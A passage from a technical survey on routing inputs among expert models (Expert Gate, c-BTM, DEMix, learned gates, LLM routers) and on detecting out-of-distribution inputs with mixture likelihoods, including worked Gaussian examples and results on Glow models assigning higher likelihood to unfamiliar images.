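Running a large generative model for every domain just to choose one of them wastes compute, and a score that takes less compute may choose equally well. *Expert Gate* (Aljundi, Chakravarty and Tuytelaars, 2016) describes a system that learns image-classification tasks in sequence without keeping the old training images. Each task gets its own classifier and a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. An autoencoder trained on birds should reconstruct a bird better than one trained on cars would. The system runs every autoencoder and loads only the classifier whose autoencoder made the smallest error.

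The autoencoders receive features from a pretrained image network rather than pixels. They all standardise these features with the same statistics so that their errors are comparable. Each autoencoder takes up about 28 MB, compared with 220 MB for a classifier. With six tasks, the autoencoders and one classifier need about 390 MB, while six classifiers would need 1,320 MB.

On three tasks (indoor scenes, birds and flowers), the gate chose the right classifier for 99.2 percent of the test images. Aljundi and colleagues then added cars, aircraft and human actions, and compared the gate with a network trained to recognise the task from the stored images of all six. The gate's average accuracy was 97.6 percent and the trained network's was 97.8 percent. When only some images from each task were stored, the network needed about 2,000 per task to approach the gate's accuracy. This experiment directly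 compares a learned router with one built from separate models of each source, but the tasks are easy to tell apart and reconstruction error is only a substitute for likelihood.

Using the most confident classifier gave an average classification accuracy of 48.7 percent over the six tasks, compared with 67.3 percent for Expert Gate.

#### Why the gate's weights are not posterior probabilities

Expert Gate converts the reconstruction errors e_i into weights with a softmax:

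w_i = exp(−e_i / t) / Σ_j exp(−e_j / t)

A lower temperature t gives more weight to the autoencoder with the smallest error. With errors of 3 and 5, the first autoencoder gets a weight of 0.73 at t = 2, the value that Aljundi and colleagues used, and 0.88 at t = 1. The same autoencoder gets the largest weight at any temperature, but how certain that choice appears depends partly on t.

The 2016 paper describes the error as an estimate of the negative log-likelihood. A later version of the passage, in the thesis *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019), instead calls it an estimate of an energy function, which is low for inputs similar to the training data and high for others. The difference matters for routing. An energy E_i defines a density exp(−E_i(x)) / Z_i, where Z_i is the integral of exp(−E_i) over all possible inputs. The log-likelihood ratio of source i to source j is then

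E_j(x) − E_i(x) + log Z_j − log Z_i

The softmax omits the two Z terms. This unfairly favors an autoencoder that reconstructs almost anything fairly well, because such an autoencoder has a large Z. The omission evidently did little harm on the six tasks.

The weights can still be useful without being probabilities. When Aljundi and colleagues ran every classifier with a weight above 0.1, only 3.7 percent of images went to more than one classifier, and average accuracy rose from 67.3 to 68.2 percent. They scored only the answer from the image's own task, so wrong answers from the extra classifiers didn't lower the accuracy.

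### c-BTM: distance to a cluster

DEMix needs labelled domains, which large collections of web text usually lack. Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, let a clustering algorithm find the domains instead. Their method, c-BTM (Cluster-Branch-Train-Merge), works as follows:

1. Represent each document by a vector based on its word frequencies.
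2. Group the vectors into clusters of equal size.
3. Make one copy of a pretrained language model per cluster and continue training each copy on its own cluster.
4. For new text, compute the vector of the text so far, measure its distance d_j to the centre of each cluster, and average the predictions of the nearest few experts with weights proportional to exp(−d_j² / T).

The router doesn't run the language models to compute these weights, so unused experts need no computation at prediction time. Using only the nearest two or four experts worked about as well as using all of them, and even the nearest one alone did better than an ordinary model with the same training budget. Four active experts of 1.3 billion parameters each, chosen from a larger collection, matched the perplexity of a single 6.7-billion-parameter model with 29 percent as much training computation.

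Before c-BTM drops the distant experts, its weights can be read as the posterior probabilities of the clusters under a simple Gaussian mixture. This holds if the document vectors in each cluster follow a Gaussian with variance T/2 in every direction and all clusters are equally common, because exp(−d_j² / T) is then proportional to the density of cluster j. But the mixture describes word-frequency vectors, and Gururangan and colleagues chose T = 0.1 because it worked well, rather than measuring the spread of the clusters.

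In c-BTM, a weight of 0.9 for a cluster means that the text's vocabulary is closest to that cluster, not that the cluster's expert assigns the text the highest likelihood. This prevents an expert with an overly broad distribution from attracting text from other clusters, but the weights stay the same even if a different expert predicts the text much better.

### A guarantee for unknown mixtures of domains

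A company that builds a router seldom knows what mix of requests the router will receive. *Principled Model Routing for Unknown Mixtures of Source Domains* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee that a router keeps the accuracy of the best source model on every mixture of the router's training domains. An earlier workshop paper by the same four researchers, *Domain Adaptation for Robust Model Routing* (2024), presents a version of the problem, an algorithm and a bound.

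In the workshop paper, each of k source domains has a sample of prompts and its own expert. A scoring function rates answers between 0 and 1, for example by the chance that a human would prefer the answer to a reference answer. Noisy but unbiased ratings are available. Every expert answers every training prompt and receives a score. The future domain is a mixture D_λ = λ₁D₁ + … + λ_kD_k with unknown shares λ. A router's regret on D_λ is the average score of the best single model minus that of the router.

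The algorithm treats training as a game between the router and an adversary that sets the shares. In each round:

1. Draw a scored prompt from every domain.
2. Compare the router's expected score on each prompt with a benchmark, which is either the best expert for that prompt or the domain's own expert.
3. Shift the adversary's shares towards domains where the router falls short.
4. Update the router to reduce the shortfall under the current shares.

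The final router is an average over all rounds. Dann and colleagues prove that, with the domain's own expert as the benchmark, the router's regret on every D_λ is, with high probability, at most the regret of a policy that knows each prompt's domain and always uses that domain's expert, plus two error terms. One term shrinks with more samples from the domains, and the other with more rounds.

It may seem odd that a router without domain labels can match a policy that has them, since the same prompt can occur in several domains. Posterior weights explain how. Suppose that λ is known and the router picks expert i with probability f(i | x) = λ_i D_i(x) / D_λ(x). If v_i(x) is expert i's expected score on prompt x, the router's average score is

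Σ_x D_λ(x) Σ_i f(i | x) v_i(x) = Σ_i λ_i Σ_x D_i(x) v_i(x)

The right-hand side equals the average score of the policy that knows the domains. The game extends this result to unknown λ, but the theorem then requires the available routers to form a convex set that contains the posterior router for every λ. A small neural network may not meet this requirement.

For example, suppose a law expert and a medicine expert each score 0.9 in their own domain and 0.5 in the other. On an equal mixture, either expert alone averages 0.7, while the router's bound is 0.9 minus the error terms. If chemistry prompts arrive instead, the future domain is no longer a mixture of the two sources, and the bound doesn't apply.

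The workshop paper includes a small test with five datasets, 11 language models and a router built from a 2-billion-parameter model. Adjusting the shares with the algorithm reduced the shortfall on the worst-case domain, compared with training the same router on fixed, equal shares. Measured against the best expert, the shortfall fell from 4.60 to 4.28 or from 2.70 to 2.37, depending on the training loss. Measured against the domain's own expert, it fell from 1.64 to 1.08 or from 0.58 to 0.23, again depending on the loss. The test doesn't compare the learned router with likelihood routing.

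### How much a learned gate can gain over likelihood

Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, apply a similar game to likelihoods. They freeze K generative experts and train a gate g that reads a whole text x and combines their likelihoods:

p_g(x) = Σ_k g(x, k) p_k(x)

The gate's weights for each text sum to 1, and the probabilities p_g(x) must also sum to 1 over all texts in the training sets. Without the second condition, the gate could put all its weight on the best expert for each text, and the probabilities would then sum to more than 1.

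Likelihood routing is a special case. If the gate gives every text the same weights w_k, the combined model is M(x) = Σ_k w_k p_k(x). By the definition of conditional probability, its prediction for the next token is

M(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_k w_k(x_<t) · p_k(x_t | x_<t)

where w_k(x_<t) is the posterior weight of expert k after the text so far. Fixed weights for whole texts therefore produce Bayes weights that change from token to token, as in DEMix with a fixed prior.

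Cortes and colleagues prove a lower bound for models that combine experts with fixed weights. Let ε_k be the KL divergence of source k from its own expert. If the sources don't overlap, at least one source diverges from the combined model by at least log(e^ε₁ + … + e^ε_K). With eight perfect experts, this is log 8, or 2.08 nats. They present the bound as a reason to use a learned gate that depends on the input. However, when all the text comes from one of several non-overlapping sources, their upper bound for the learned gate reduces to the same expression, so the two bounds don't show that the gate does better in that case.

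Another inequality in the paper bounds the advantage that a learned gate of this kind can have over Bayes weights with an equal prior. No gate weight exceeds 1, so p_g(x) is at most Σ_k p_k(x), which is K times the likelihood under an equal-weight mixture. The gate's advantage is therefore at most log K nats on any whole text, or about 0.002 nats per token for eight experts and a text of 1,000 tokens. A router that chooses new weights for every token can gain more, for instance when a document switches between prose and code.

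In experiments, the learned gate had a lower loss than other trained models of the same size. Cortes and colleagues trained three experts on Wikipedia, computer code and educational web pages, with about 20 million parameters in total including the gate. The gate's loss was 4.994 nats per token, compared with 5.080 for a standard mixture-of-experts model, which learns to route each token between internal subnetworks, and 5.133 for a single model trained on all the data. With different data splits, the gate still had the lowest average loss, but the spread between runs was larger than the differences between models. If the gate gives each text one set of weights, as in the theory, the loss of a Bayes mixture of the same three experts would be at most 1.1 nats per text higher than the gate's.

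Both approaches have to run all the experts to score a text, and the learned gate also needs the complete text before it can set its weights, which is a drawback for generation. To address this, the paper trains a second router to imitate the gate using only the preceding tokens. On an artificial task with one source that counts upwards and another that counts downwards, this router did almost as well as the original gate.

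### Routing between general-purpose language models

Today's routers often choose between models that can all handle the same requests but differ in quality and price. According to *Federate the Router* (2026), the typical goal is to balance accuracy against cost, which routers learn to do from past queries. *MESS+* (Woisetschläger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a service-level agreement, which sets a minimum quality that the provider must deliver while trying to keep its costs low.

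The likelihood of a prompt is poorly suited to this choice because it measures how well a model predicts the question, not whether the model will answer it correctly. A small and a large model may assign similar likelihoods to an arithmetic problem that only the large one can solve. Computing the likelihood under every model would also mean running the expensive ones on each prompt, which the router is supposed to avoid.

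Perplexity can still help to describe the models in advance. *Cost-Aware Contrastive Routing for LLMs* (2025) represents prompts and models as points in one space. For models available only through a commercial interface, the description is based on perplexity. The method routes each incoming prompt by a nearest-neighbour search, without comparing the prompt's likelihoods under all the candidate models.

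Likelihood routing lets an engineer add an expert without retraining a router. This used to be an advantage over learned routers, but newer ones aim for the same flexibility. Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, propose a router that can use language models it did not encounter during training. *Cost-Aware Contrastive Routing for LLMs* presents a router that needs no retraining when the set of models changes.

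### Low loss on an unseen domain is not detection

DEMix predicts text from unseen domains fairly well, but the concentration of its expert weights doesn't reliably indicate whether a domain is unseen. Gururangan and colleagues found that two unseen domains, computer code from GitHub and commercial contracts, both went mainly to the expert for web pages. For Reddit comments, which were in the training data, the Reddit expert got only about 80 percent of the weight, and most of the rest went to the experts for web pages and news.

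A threshold on perplexity would also be an unreliable way to detect unseen domains. In the largest DEMix model, perplexity on the familiar domains ranges from 6.7 for court opinions to 28.1 for Reddit comments. The average for the unseen domains is 17.0, so a threshold low enough to flag a typical unseen domain would also flag Reddit comments.

Routing weights based on distance or reconstruction error instead of likelihood also fail to show when an input is far from every expert's data. In c-BTM, a text at squared distances of 1.0 and 1.2 from two clusters gives the nearer expert a weight of 0.88. A text at squared distances of 101.0 and 101.2 gives the same weight, although it is far from both clusters. Expert Gate's softmax likewise depends only on the differences between reconstruction errors.

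Training an additional expert for each of the eight unseen domains lowered the largest DEMix model's average perplexity on them from 17.0 to 12.5. The researchers had chosen the new domains and supplied the text for each, so DEMix didn't have to detect that any of them was new.

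## Recognising an input that no model fits

Routing chooses among known experts, whereas novelty detection determines whether an input came from any of them. Posterior weights cannot show whether an input is novel, because Bayes' rule computes them on the assumption that one of the listed experts produced it. The weights always add up to 1, even when the input is improbable under every expert.

### High weights far from all the data

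The Gaussian experts A = N(0, 1) and B = N(6, 1), with equal prior weights, illustrate the problem.

| x | Log density under A | Log density under B | Larger posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.9 | −8.9 | 0.998 (A) |
| 3 | −5.4 | −5.4 | 0.5 (tie) |
| −20 | −200.9 | −338.9 | 1, to within about 10⁻⁶⁰ (A) |

The router's maximum weight is lowest at x = 3, only three standard deviations from each mean, and rises with distance from that point. At x = −20, the router favours A by 138 nats, even though source A would produce a value of −20 or lower with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹. A test that treats a low maximum weight as a sign of novelty would therefore flag x = 3 before x = −20.

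To reject an input like x = −20, a system needs more than the ratios between experts. It can apply a threshold to the density of the whole mixture, apply a separate one for each expert, or add a component that stands for "none of these".

### A threshold on the whole mixture

The simplest rule uses the denominator of Bayes' rule, which routing computes anyway:

1. Add up the weighted likelihoods to get the mixture's density, M(x) = π₁ p₁(x) + … + π_K p_K(x).
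2. Compute log M(x) for held-out inputs from all the sources, and choose a threshold that, say, 1 percent of them fall below.
3. Reject any new input below the threshold and route the rest.

In the Gaussian example, the threshold on log M is −4.86, so the rule accepts inputs from −2.55 to 2.58 and from 3.42 to 8.55. It accepts x = 2, where log M is −3.6, and rejects x = −20, where log M is about −202. It also rejects x = 3, in the gap between the experts.

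M(x) is a probability density because the prior weights add up to 1. Comparing it with a threshold is Bishop's density test, and the experts are only the engineer's way of building p_in. Like any density threshold, this is equivalent to a likelihood-ratio test against a uniform alternative. Splitting one model into experts may improve the estimate of p_in, for instance if a single network blurs several sources together. But it doesn't fix the failures that come from thresholding a density, many of which researchers have measured on images.

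The split can do little by itself. M(x) is at least as large as any of its weighted terms, so with ten equally weighted experts, its logarithm is at most 2.3 nats below the highest log density that any expert assigns to x. This difference is negligible for a small colour image. If even one expert gives an unfamiliar image a high density, the mixture does too.

*Don't Collapse Your Features*, a preprint by Ray (2026), applies the same reasoning to a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, fitted to the internal features of an image classifier. Ray claims that distance to the nearest class centre, scaled by the spread of the features, ranks inputs exactly as the mixture's density does, which would make it the optimal test against a uniform alternative. The proof establishes a slightly weaker result, that the two scores, suitably scaled, differ by at most a constant, which is log 10 for ten equally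 common classes. In the example with two Gaussians, x = 3 and x = −3 are equally far from the nearest mean, but log M is −5.4 at the first and −6.1 at the second, because both experts contribute at x = 3.

### A separate threshold for each expert

A single threshold treats sources unequally if some are more varied than others. Suppose the experts are N(0, 1) and N(100, 400), with standard deviations of 1 and 20. If a threshold on the mixture's density rejects 1 percent of familiar inputs overall, it rejects 1.9 percent of those from the broad source and only 0.07 percent of those from the narrow one.

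Alternatively, a detector can choose the winning expert first, then compare the log density that expert assigns to the input with a cut-off set for that expert alone. The cut-off might be the value that 1 percent of held-out inputs from the expert's own source fall below. In DEMix, this would keep the detector from flagging Reddit comments merely because Reddit is harder to predict than court opinions.

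The change affects which unfamiliar inputs are accepted. With the broad and narrow experts, the mixture threshold accepts x = 3, although it is three standard deviations from the narrow expert's mean, while the separate threshold rejects it. At x = 50, which is 2.5 standard deviations from the broad expert's mean, the mixture threshold rejects the input and the separate threshold accepts it. When the experts are equally broad, such as N(0, 1) and N(6, 1), the two rules accept nearly the same inputs.

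Using a separate threshold for each expert still assumes an alternative distribution. Where the experts barely overlap, its density is constant within the region where one expert dominates, but may differ between regions.

*Hierarchically Gated Experts for Efficient Online Continual Learning* (Luong and Thielscher, 2024) uses a version of this rule to detect new tasks in a stream of training data. Its system extends Expert Gate, so it chooses the expert whose autoencoder makes the smallest error. For each expert, the system tracks a moving average μ of the training loss and a measure σ of how much that loss varies. If the loss on a new sample exceeds μ + εσ, where ε is set in advance, the system sets the sample aside as a possible misfit.

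### A component for "none of these"

Another option is to give the unknown its own density p₀ and prior weight π₀ and include it in Bayes' rule:

w₀(x) = π₀ p₀(x) / (π₀ p₀(x) + π₁ p₁(x) + … + π_K p_K(x))

The weights still add up to 1, but most of the weight can now go to the extra component instead of an expert. Suppose this component is a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 400, and its prior weight is 0.01. Experts A and B share the remaining 0.99 equally. Each score below is a log density plus a log prior weight.

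| Component | Prior weight | Score at x = 2 | Score at x = −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: N(0, 1) | 0.495 | −3.6 | −201.6 |
| B: N(6, 1) | 0.495 | −9.6 | −339.6 |
| None of these: N(3, 400) | 0.01 | −8.5 | −9.2 |

The extra component spreads its probability widely, so its density is low everywhere, and it scores highest only where both experts assign even less, which is below −3.73 and above 9.73. At x = −20, it scores 192 nats higher than the better expert. At x = 2, expert A has a weight of 0.990 and the extra component has 0.007.

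The test with the added component accepts x = 3, which both kinds of threshold reject, because it is less strict rather than because its form is different. Between x = −20 and x = 26, the log density of N(3, 400) varies by only 0.66 nats, so over this range the component behaves almost like the uniform alternative. With a prior of 0.01, it acts roughly like a threshold of −8.5 on the experts' combined log density, which is far more lenient than −4.86. Raising the prior to 0.5 would move the lower boundary to −2.16 and add a second rejected region between 2.15 and 3.85, which includes x = 3.

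An added component differs more from a density threshold if p₀ has its own structure, as a model trained on varied background data does. The choice of p₀ then matters a great deal. The added component's advantage over a threshold is that w₀ is a probability of novelty, provided that p₀ and π₀ describe the unfamiliar inputs correctly.

Zhang and Wischik distinguish outlier detection from OOD detection. In the Gaussian example, a new source with distribution N(0, 0.01) would place nearly all its inputs within 0.3 of A's mean. These inputs come from a different distribution, but none of them is an outlier, and all three rules would accept them.

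### CN-DPM: creating experts from a stream

In 2020, Lee and colleagues used an added component to decide when a continual learning system should create a new expert. In continual learning, a network learns from a stream of changing data without losing what it learned earlier. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025), an overview of the field, explains that many methods rely on clear boundaries between tasks to consolidate each one. Lee and colleagues wanted a system that could work without being given these boundaries or the number of tasks in advance.

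Their system, the Continual Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture (CN-DPM), gives each expert a classifier, p_k(y | x), and a variational autoencoder that estimates the density of the inputs, p_k(x). A Dirichlet process mixture is a mixture model with no fixed number of components. A concentration parameter α controls how readily it adds one. For each labelled training example (x, y), CN-DPM does the following:

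1. Score every existing expert by N_k · p_k(y | x) · p_k(x), where N_k is the number of examples assigned to it so far. Examples can be shared, so N_k need not be a whole number.
2. Score a potential new expert by α · p₀(y | x) · p₀(x), where p₀ comes from a network with random, untrained weights.
3. If an existing expert scores highest, train the existing experts on the example in proportion to their scores.
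4. If the potential new expert scores highest, store the example in a short-term memory.
5. When the memory is full, pause the stream, train a new expert on the stored examples until it converges, and empty the memory.

The memory is necessary because a neural network trained on a single example would badly overfit. In the main experiments, the memory held 500 or 1,000 images. All the examples in it go to the same new expert, so the method assumes they came from one source. Lee and colleagues found this assumption acceptable when neighbouring examples in the stream are closely related.

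The Gaussian example is a small version of this procedure, without labels. If A and B have 495 examples each and α is 10, the prior weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, as before. N(3, 400) stands in for the untrained network. An input at −20 then goes into the memory. Once the memory holds 100 similar inputs, the system might fit a new expert, N(−20, 1), with a count of 100. The next input at −20 would go to this expert with a weight of about 0.997.

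#### What the concentration parameter does

In theory, α expresses a prior belief about how many sources there are, but the researchers tuned it as a threshold. For classification on handwritten digits they set log α to −400, or α to about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which as a prior belief would make a second source practically impossible. With this setting, an input goes to the untrained network rather than to an expert with 12,000 examples only if the network's combined log score for image and label is about 409 nats higher than the expert's.

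The data consisted of five tasks with two digits each. At log α = −600, CN-DPM created 3.2 experts on average and classified 54.0 percent of the test images correctly. At −400 it created five experts and reached 93.2 percent. At 80 it created 14.4 experts and reached 93.5 percent, with almost three times as many parameters as at −400.

In their classification experiments, Lee and colleagues chose α so that the number of experts matched the number of tasks, so the results don't show that CN-DPM can discover an unknown number of sources without tuning. The researchers suggest tuning α on early tasks and keeping that value for later ones, which should work if new sources differ from the old ones by about as much as the old ones differ from each other.

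#### Prediction without a "none of these" option

For a test image, CN-DPM averages the existing classifiers' predictions, weighted by N_k · p_k(x). It does not use the untrained network at this stage, so although it can recognise a new source during training, it cannot reject an unfamiliar test image.

During training, the score also includes the label, which provides evidence that is missing at test time. A classifier trained on zeros and ones should give the label "2" a low probability even if its autoencoder assigns the image a fairly high density. Lee and colleagues strengthened this effect on the digit and CIFAR tasks by sharpening the classifiers' probabilities, which the image likelihoods would otherwise have outweighed.

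#### Accuracy in 2020

The experiments split standard image collections into sequences of tasks. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes. The CIFAR-10 sequence has five tasks, and the CIFAR-100 sequence has 20. The table gives classification accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs. All rows except the last are for a single pass through the data.

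| Method | MNIST, 5 tasks | MNIST, then SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, trained in order | 19.4 | 83.4 | 18.1 | 2.4 |
| One network, replaying stored images | 85.7 | 94.1 | 44.0 | 10.0 |
| CN-DPM | 93.2 | 94.5 | 45.2 | 20.1 |
| One network, shuffled data | 96.2 | 95.2 | 62.8 | 20.5 |
| One network, shuffled data, many passes | 98.6 | 96.7 | 93.2 | 73.8 |

CN-DPM's advantage over replay was large on the five MNIST tasks and on CIFAR-100, where it also had more parameters (19.2 million against 11.2 million). The advantage was small on CIFAR-10 and smaller still on MNIST followed by SVHN. When the whole sequence of CIFAR-10 tasks was repeated ten times, replay did better, reaching 51.4 percent against CN-DPM's 47.1 percent.

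These figures measure classification accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about novelty detection. The most useful comparison is on MNIST with four passes per task, where CN-DPM reached 93.8 percent when it received the task labels during training and 93.7 percent when it had to infer the expert itself. Having to recognise new digits in the stream therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. CN-DPM also worked with gradual transitions instead of sharp task boundaries, reaching 93.2 percent with a single pass.

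On natural images, routing was less accurate than classification. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the right classifier for each task was 88.2 percent accurate on CIFAR-10 and 55.2 percent accurate on CIFAR-100. But the autoencoders identified the right task for only 48.2 and 31.1 percent of the images, compared with 20 and 5 percent by chance. The researchers concluded that better density estimates would help most.

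#### Later methods for detecting change

Later systems often wait for several inputs before declaring a new source. When the loss on a sample exceeds its expert's threshold, Luong and Thielscher consider three explanations: the sample is an outlier from a familiar task, it belongs to another task, or training has temporarily made the expert worse. If the loss falls back at once, the sample was an outlier. If it stays high, the system compares the set-aside samples with stored examples from the expert's own task:

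Z = |μ_new − μ_old| / (σ_old / √n)

Here μ_new and μ_old are the mean losses on the two sets, σ_old is the standard deviation of the losses on the stored examples, and n is the number of stored examples. If the stored losses have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 over 25 examples, a mean of 1.6 on the new samples gives Z = 6. The method adds a new expert when Z is high and otherwise trains the old one further. Comparing both sets under the same expert helps distinguish a new task from a general deterioration in that expert's performance. The method assumes sharp task boundaries, whereas CN-DPM also worked with gradual ones.

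Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) object in *LargeMonitor* that CN-DPM and similar systems detect a change in the data without identifying its cause. Their system passes each batch of images through a large, pretrained vision model and measures how similar the resulting features are to those of recent batches, rather than using the experts' likelihoods. A running total grows while the similarity stays clearly below its recent median, and a large enough total triggers an alarm. A second model, which processes both images and text, then classifies the change as a new class, a new visual domain, corrupted data or a false alarm.

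Yuan and colleagues report that the system improves existing continual-learning methods, but their twelve baselines do not include CN-DPM. Their detector also addresses a slightly different problem, because it compares new data only with the recent past. Data from a source last seen long ago could therefore trigger an alarm even though an expert for that source already exists.

### Gate weights as a novelty score

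Many mixtures of experts have no density models. A learned gate computes the weights directly from the input, usually by applying a softmax to one score per expert, and training adjusts these scores to improve the final prediction.

Such a gate can produce exactly the same weights as likelihood routing. For A and B, the log-likelihood ratio is 18 − 6x, which is linear in x, so a gate with a slope of −6 and an intercept of 18 would match the router at every x. At x = −20, both would give A a weight of almost 1. But the likelihood router also computes the log density of −201, which an engineer can compare with a threshold. The gate computes only the difference of 138, and no rule applied to its weights can recover the density.

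Learned experts also need not correspond to separate sources. Several may handle the same familiar images equally well, and the gate can then divide its weight among them without harming the prediction. Evenly spread weights may therefore mean that the input is ordinary and the experts are interchangeable on it.

Ray tested gate weights as an OOD score in 2026. The mixture had five small expert networks on top of a shared image network, with a linear gate, and was trained to classify CIFAR-10. Its OOD score was 1 minus the largest gate weight. The baseline was an ordinary classifier, with 1 minus its largest class probability as the score. The table gives the AUROC for each set of unfamiliar images.

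| OOD images | Largest gate weight | Largest class probability |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.721 | 0.859 |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes unlike those in CIFAR-10 | 0.644 | 0.827 |
| Random noise | 0.749 | 0.914 |
| Average | 0.705 | 0.867 |

Only one of the eleven baselines had a lower average than the gate. The mixture classified familiar images slightly better than the ordinary network, with 88.4 percent accuracy against 87.1 percent, so poor classification doesn't explain the gate's low average. The evidence is narrow because it comes from a single-author preprint that tests one mixture, trained once on one dataset, and doesn't compare the gate with a router built from likelihoods.

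Language models show a similar weakness. *Variational Routing* (2026) fine-tuned Granite, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters, on elementary science questions. Its OOD score was the entropy of the gate weights, which is high when the weights are spread evenly. The AUROC was 0.61 and 0.63 on two other sets of science questions and 0.68 on both medical and legal questions, for an average of 0.652.

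The paper then trained another network to estimate the uncertainty in the gate's scores before the softmax turns them into weights. Using the total variance of these scores raised the average AUROC to 0.749, with most of the gain on medical and legal questions. On the easier of the two science sets, this variance did no better than the ordinary gate. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) also found that variance in the gate's scores detects unfamiliar questions better than entropy, with an AUROC of 0.786 against 0.679 for the ordinary router. *Variational Routing* gives the same two figures for medical questions, so the papers probably report the same experiment rather than independent results.

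## Measured failures of single-model likelihood

A density threshold can only detect unfamiliar inputs if they receive lower likelihoods than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this on standard image collections and found several pairs of collections where the unfamiliar images received higher likelihoods. For example, models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers.

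### House numbers and handwritten digits

The main experiments used Glow, a normalizing flow. The researchers trained one Glow on CIFAR-10 and another on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing. They used each model to score test images from its own dataset and images of the same size from an unfamiliar one. For reference, they trained a Glow on each of the two unfamiliar datasets. The table gives average scores in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely.

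| Glow trained on | Own training images | Own test images | Unfamiliar test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| SVHN | – | 2.057 | – |
| MNIST | – | 1.262 | – |

A model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns images of house numbers a higher log-likelihood than CIFAR-10 test images. The average difference is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image over 3,072 dimensions. Similarly, a model trained on images of clothing assigns handwritten digits a higher log-likelihood than clothing, by about 880 bits per image over 784 dimensions. Histograms show that the whole range of scores shifts, so a few outliers don't explain the averages. A threshold that rejects the least likely 1 percent of CIFAR-10 images would accept a typical house number.

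Poor training is unlikely to explain the failure. The Glow model was smaller than the original so that it would fit on one graphics processor, and it scored 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, against 3.35 for the full-sized version. That difference is about a tenth of the margin by which the house-number images scored better than CIFAR-10. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) independently found the same failure with Glow in *WAIC, but Why?*, reporting an AUROC of only 0.075.

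Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in other datasets. A Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to portraits. One trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, assigned much higher likelihoods to house numbers than to ImageNet images, and modestly higher ones to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The problem also appeared in PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, and in a variational autoencoder, on both original dataset pairs. These models compute their scores in different ways, so the problem isn't specific to flows.

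The failure depends on which dataset the model was trained on. A Glow trained on SVHN correctly assigned lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images, and one trained on MNIST correctly assigned lower likelihoods to images of clothing than to digits. A benchmark that tested only these pairings would make likelihood look reliable. Rejecting high-likelihood inputs instead would catch SVHN images under the CIFAR-10 model but accept CIFAR-10 images under the SVHN model.

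Blank images received the highest likelihoods of all. The CIFAR-10 model assigned a uniformly mid-grey image 0.589 bits per dimension, about 8,800 bits fewer in total than the average CIFAR-10 test image. The Fashion-MNIST model assigned an entirely black image 0.339 bits per dimension. Random images received 15.773 and 8.686 bits per dimension under the two models, making them less likely than under a uniform distribution, which assigns 8. A density threshold therefore rejects random images, as expected of a test against a uniform alternative, but accepts blank ones.

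### The constant-volume control

Nalisnick and colleagues measured the two terms of the flow's log-likelihood separately on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The log-density of the transformed image was slightly lower for SVHN, as out-of-distribution detection requires. But the volume term, which corrects for stretching, was higher for SVHN by a larger margin, so SVHN had the higher total log-likelihood.

This suggested that the volume term was the cause, so the researchers trained a version of Glow in which the term is the same for every input, by replacing the layers that rescale parts of the image by input-dependent amounts with layers that only shift them. A constant term cannot affect the ranking of two images, yet images of house numbers still received higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 training images.

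Stopping training early would not have helped either, because the ordinary Glow assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images throughout training. These controls rule out two simple remedies but do not establish the cause, which later researchers have looked for both in the images and in the models' errors.

### Why the same scores can support routing

House-number images average 2.057 bits per dimension under the SVHN model in the table and 2.389 under the CIFAR-10 model. Over 3,072 dimensions, that difference of 0.332 means the SVHN model needs about 1,020 fewer bits per image on average. For handwritten digits, the MNIST model needs 0.571 fewer bits per dimension than the Fashion-MNIST model, or about 450 fewer bits per image.

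The score of 2.389 is therefore misleading for novelty detection but useful for routing. A novelty detector compares it with 3.464, the same model's score on different images, and accepts the house number. For routing, the comparison is with the SVHN model's score of 2.057 on the same images, so the router chooses the SVHN model. If house numbers are easy for almost any image model to predict, both of the router's scores are lower, and much of the effect cancels.

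The 1,020-bit lead is calculated from two averages, so it does not measure routing accuracy. An average log ratio can favour the right source even when most inputs are routed to the wrong one, as in the urn example. A lead this large makes that unlikely, but we would need the log ratios of individual images to know how many a router would misplace.

The table also doesn't show which model would assign CIFAR-10 images the higher likelihood. The CIFAR-10 model would do so on average only if the SVHN model gave them an average of more than 3.464 bits per dimension. The histogram for the SVHN model shows that CIFAR-10 images score worse than house numbers, which average 2.057, but Nalisnick and colleagues don't report an average for the CIFAR-10 images.

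Adding an SVHN expert makes house numbers in-distribution, but it doesn't help with images from sources that no expert was trained on. The CIFAR-10 expert would still assign a mid-grey image a much higher likelihood than the average CIFAR-10 photograph, so a threshold on the mixture's likelihood would accept it.

### Averaging models trained on the same data

Nalisnick and colleagues also tried an ensemble. They trained five Glow models on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points and averaged their likelihoods:

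p(x) = (p₁(x) + … + p₅(x)) / 5

House-number images kept almost exactly the same advantage. This is unsurprising because the average is at most 2.3 bits below the highest-scoring model. Averaging could remove a 3,300-bit lead only if the models disagreed by thousands of bits.

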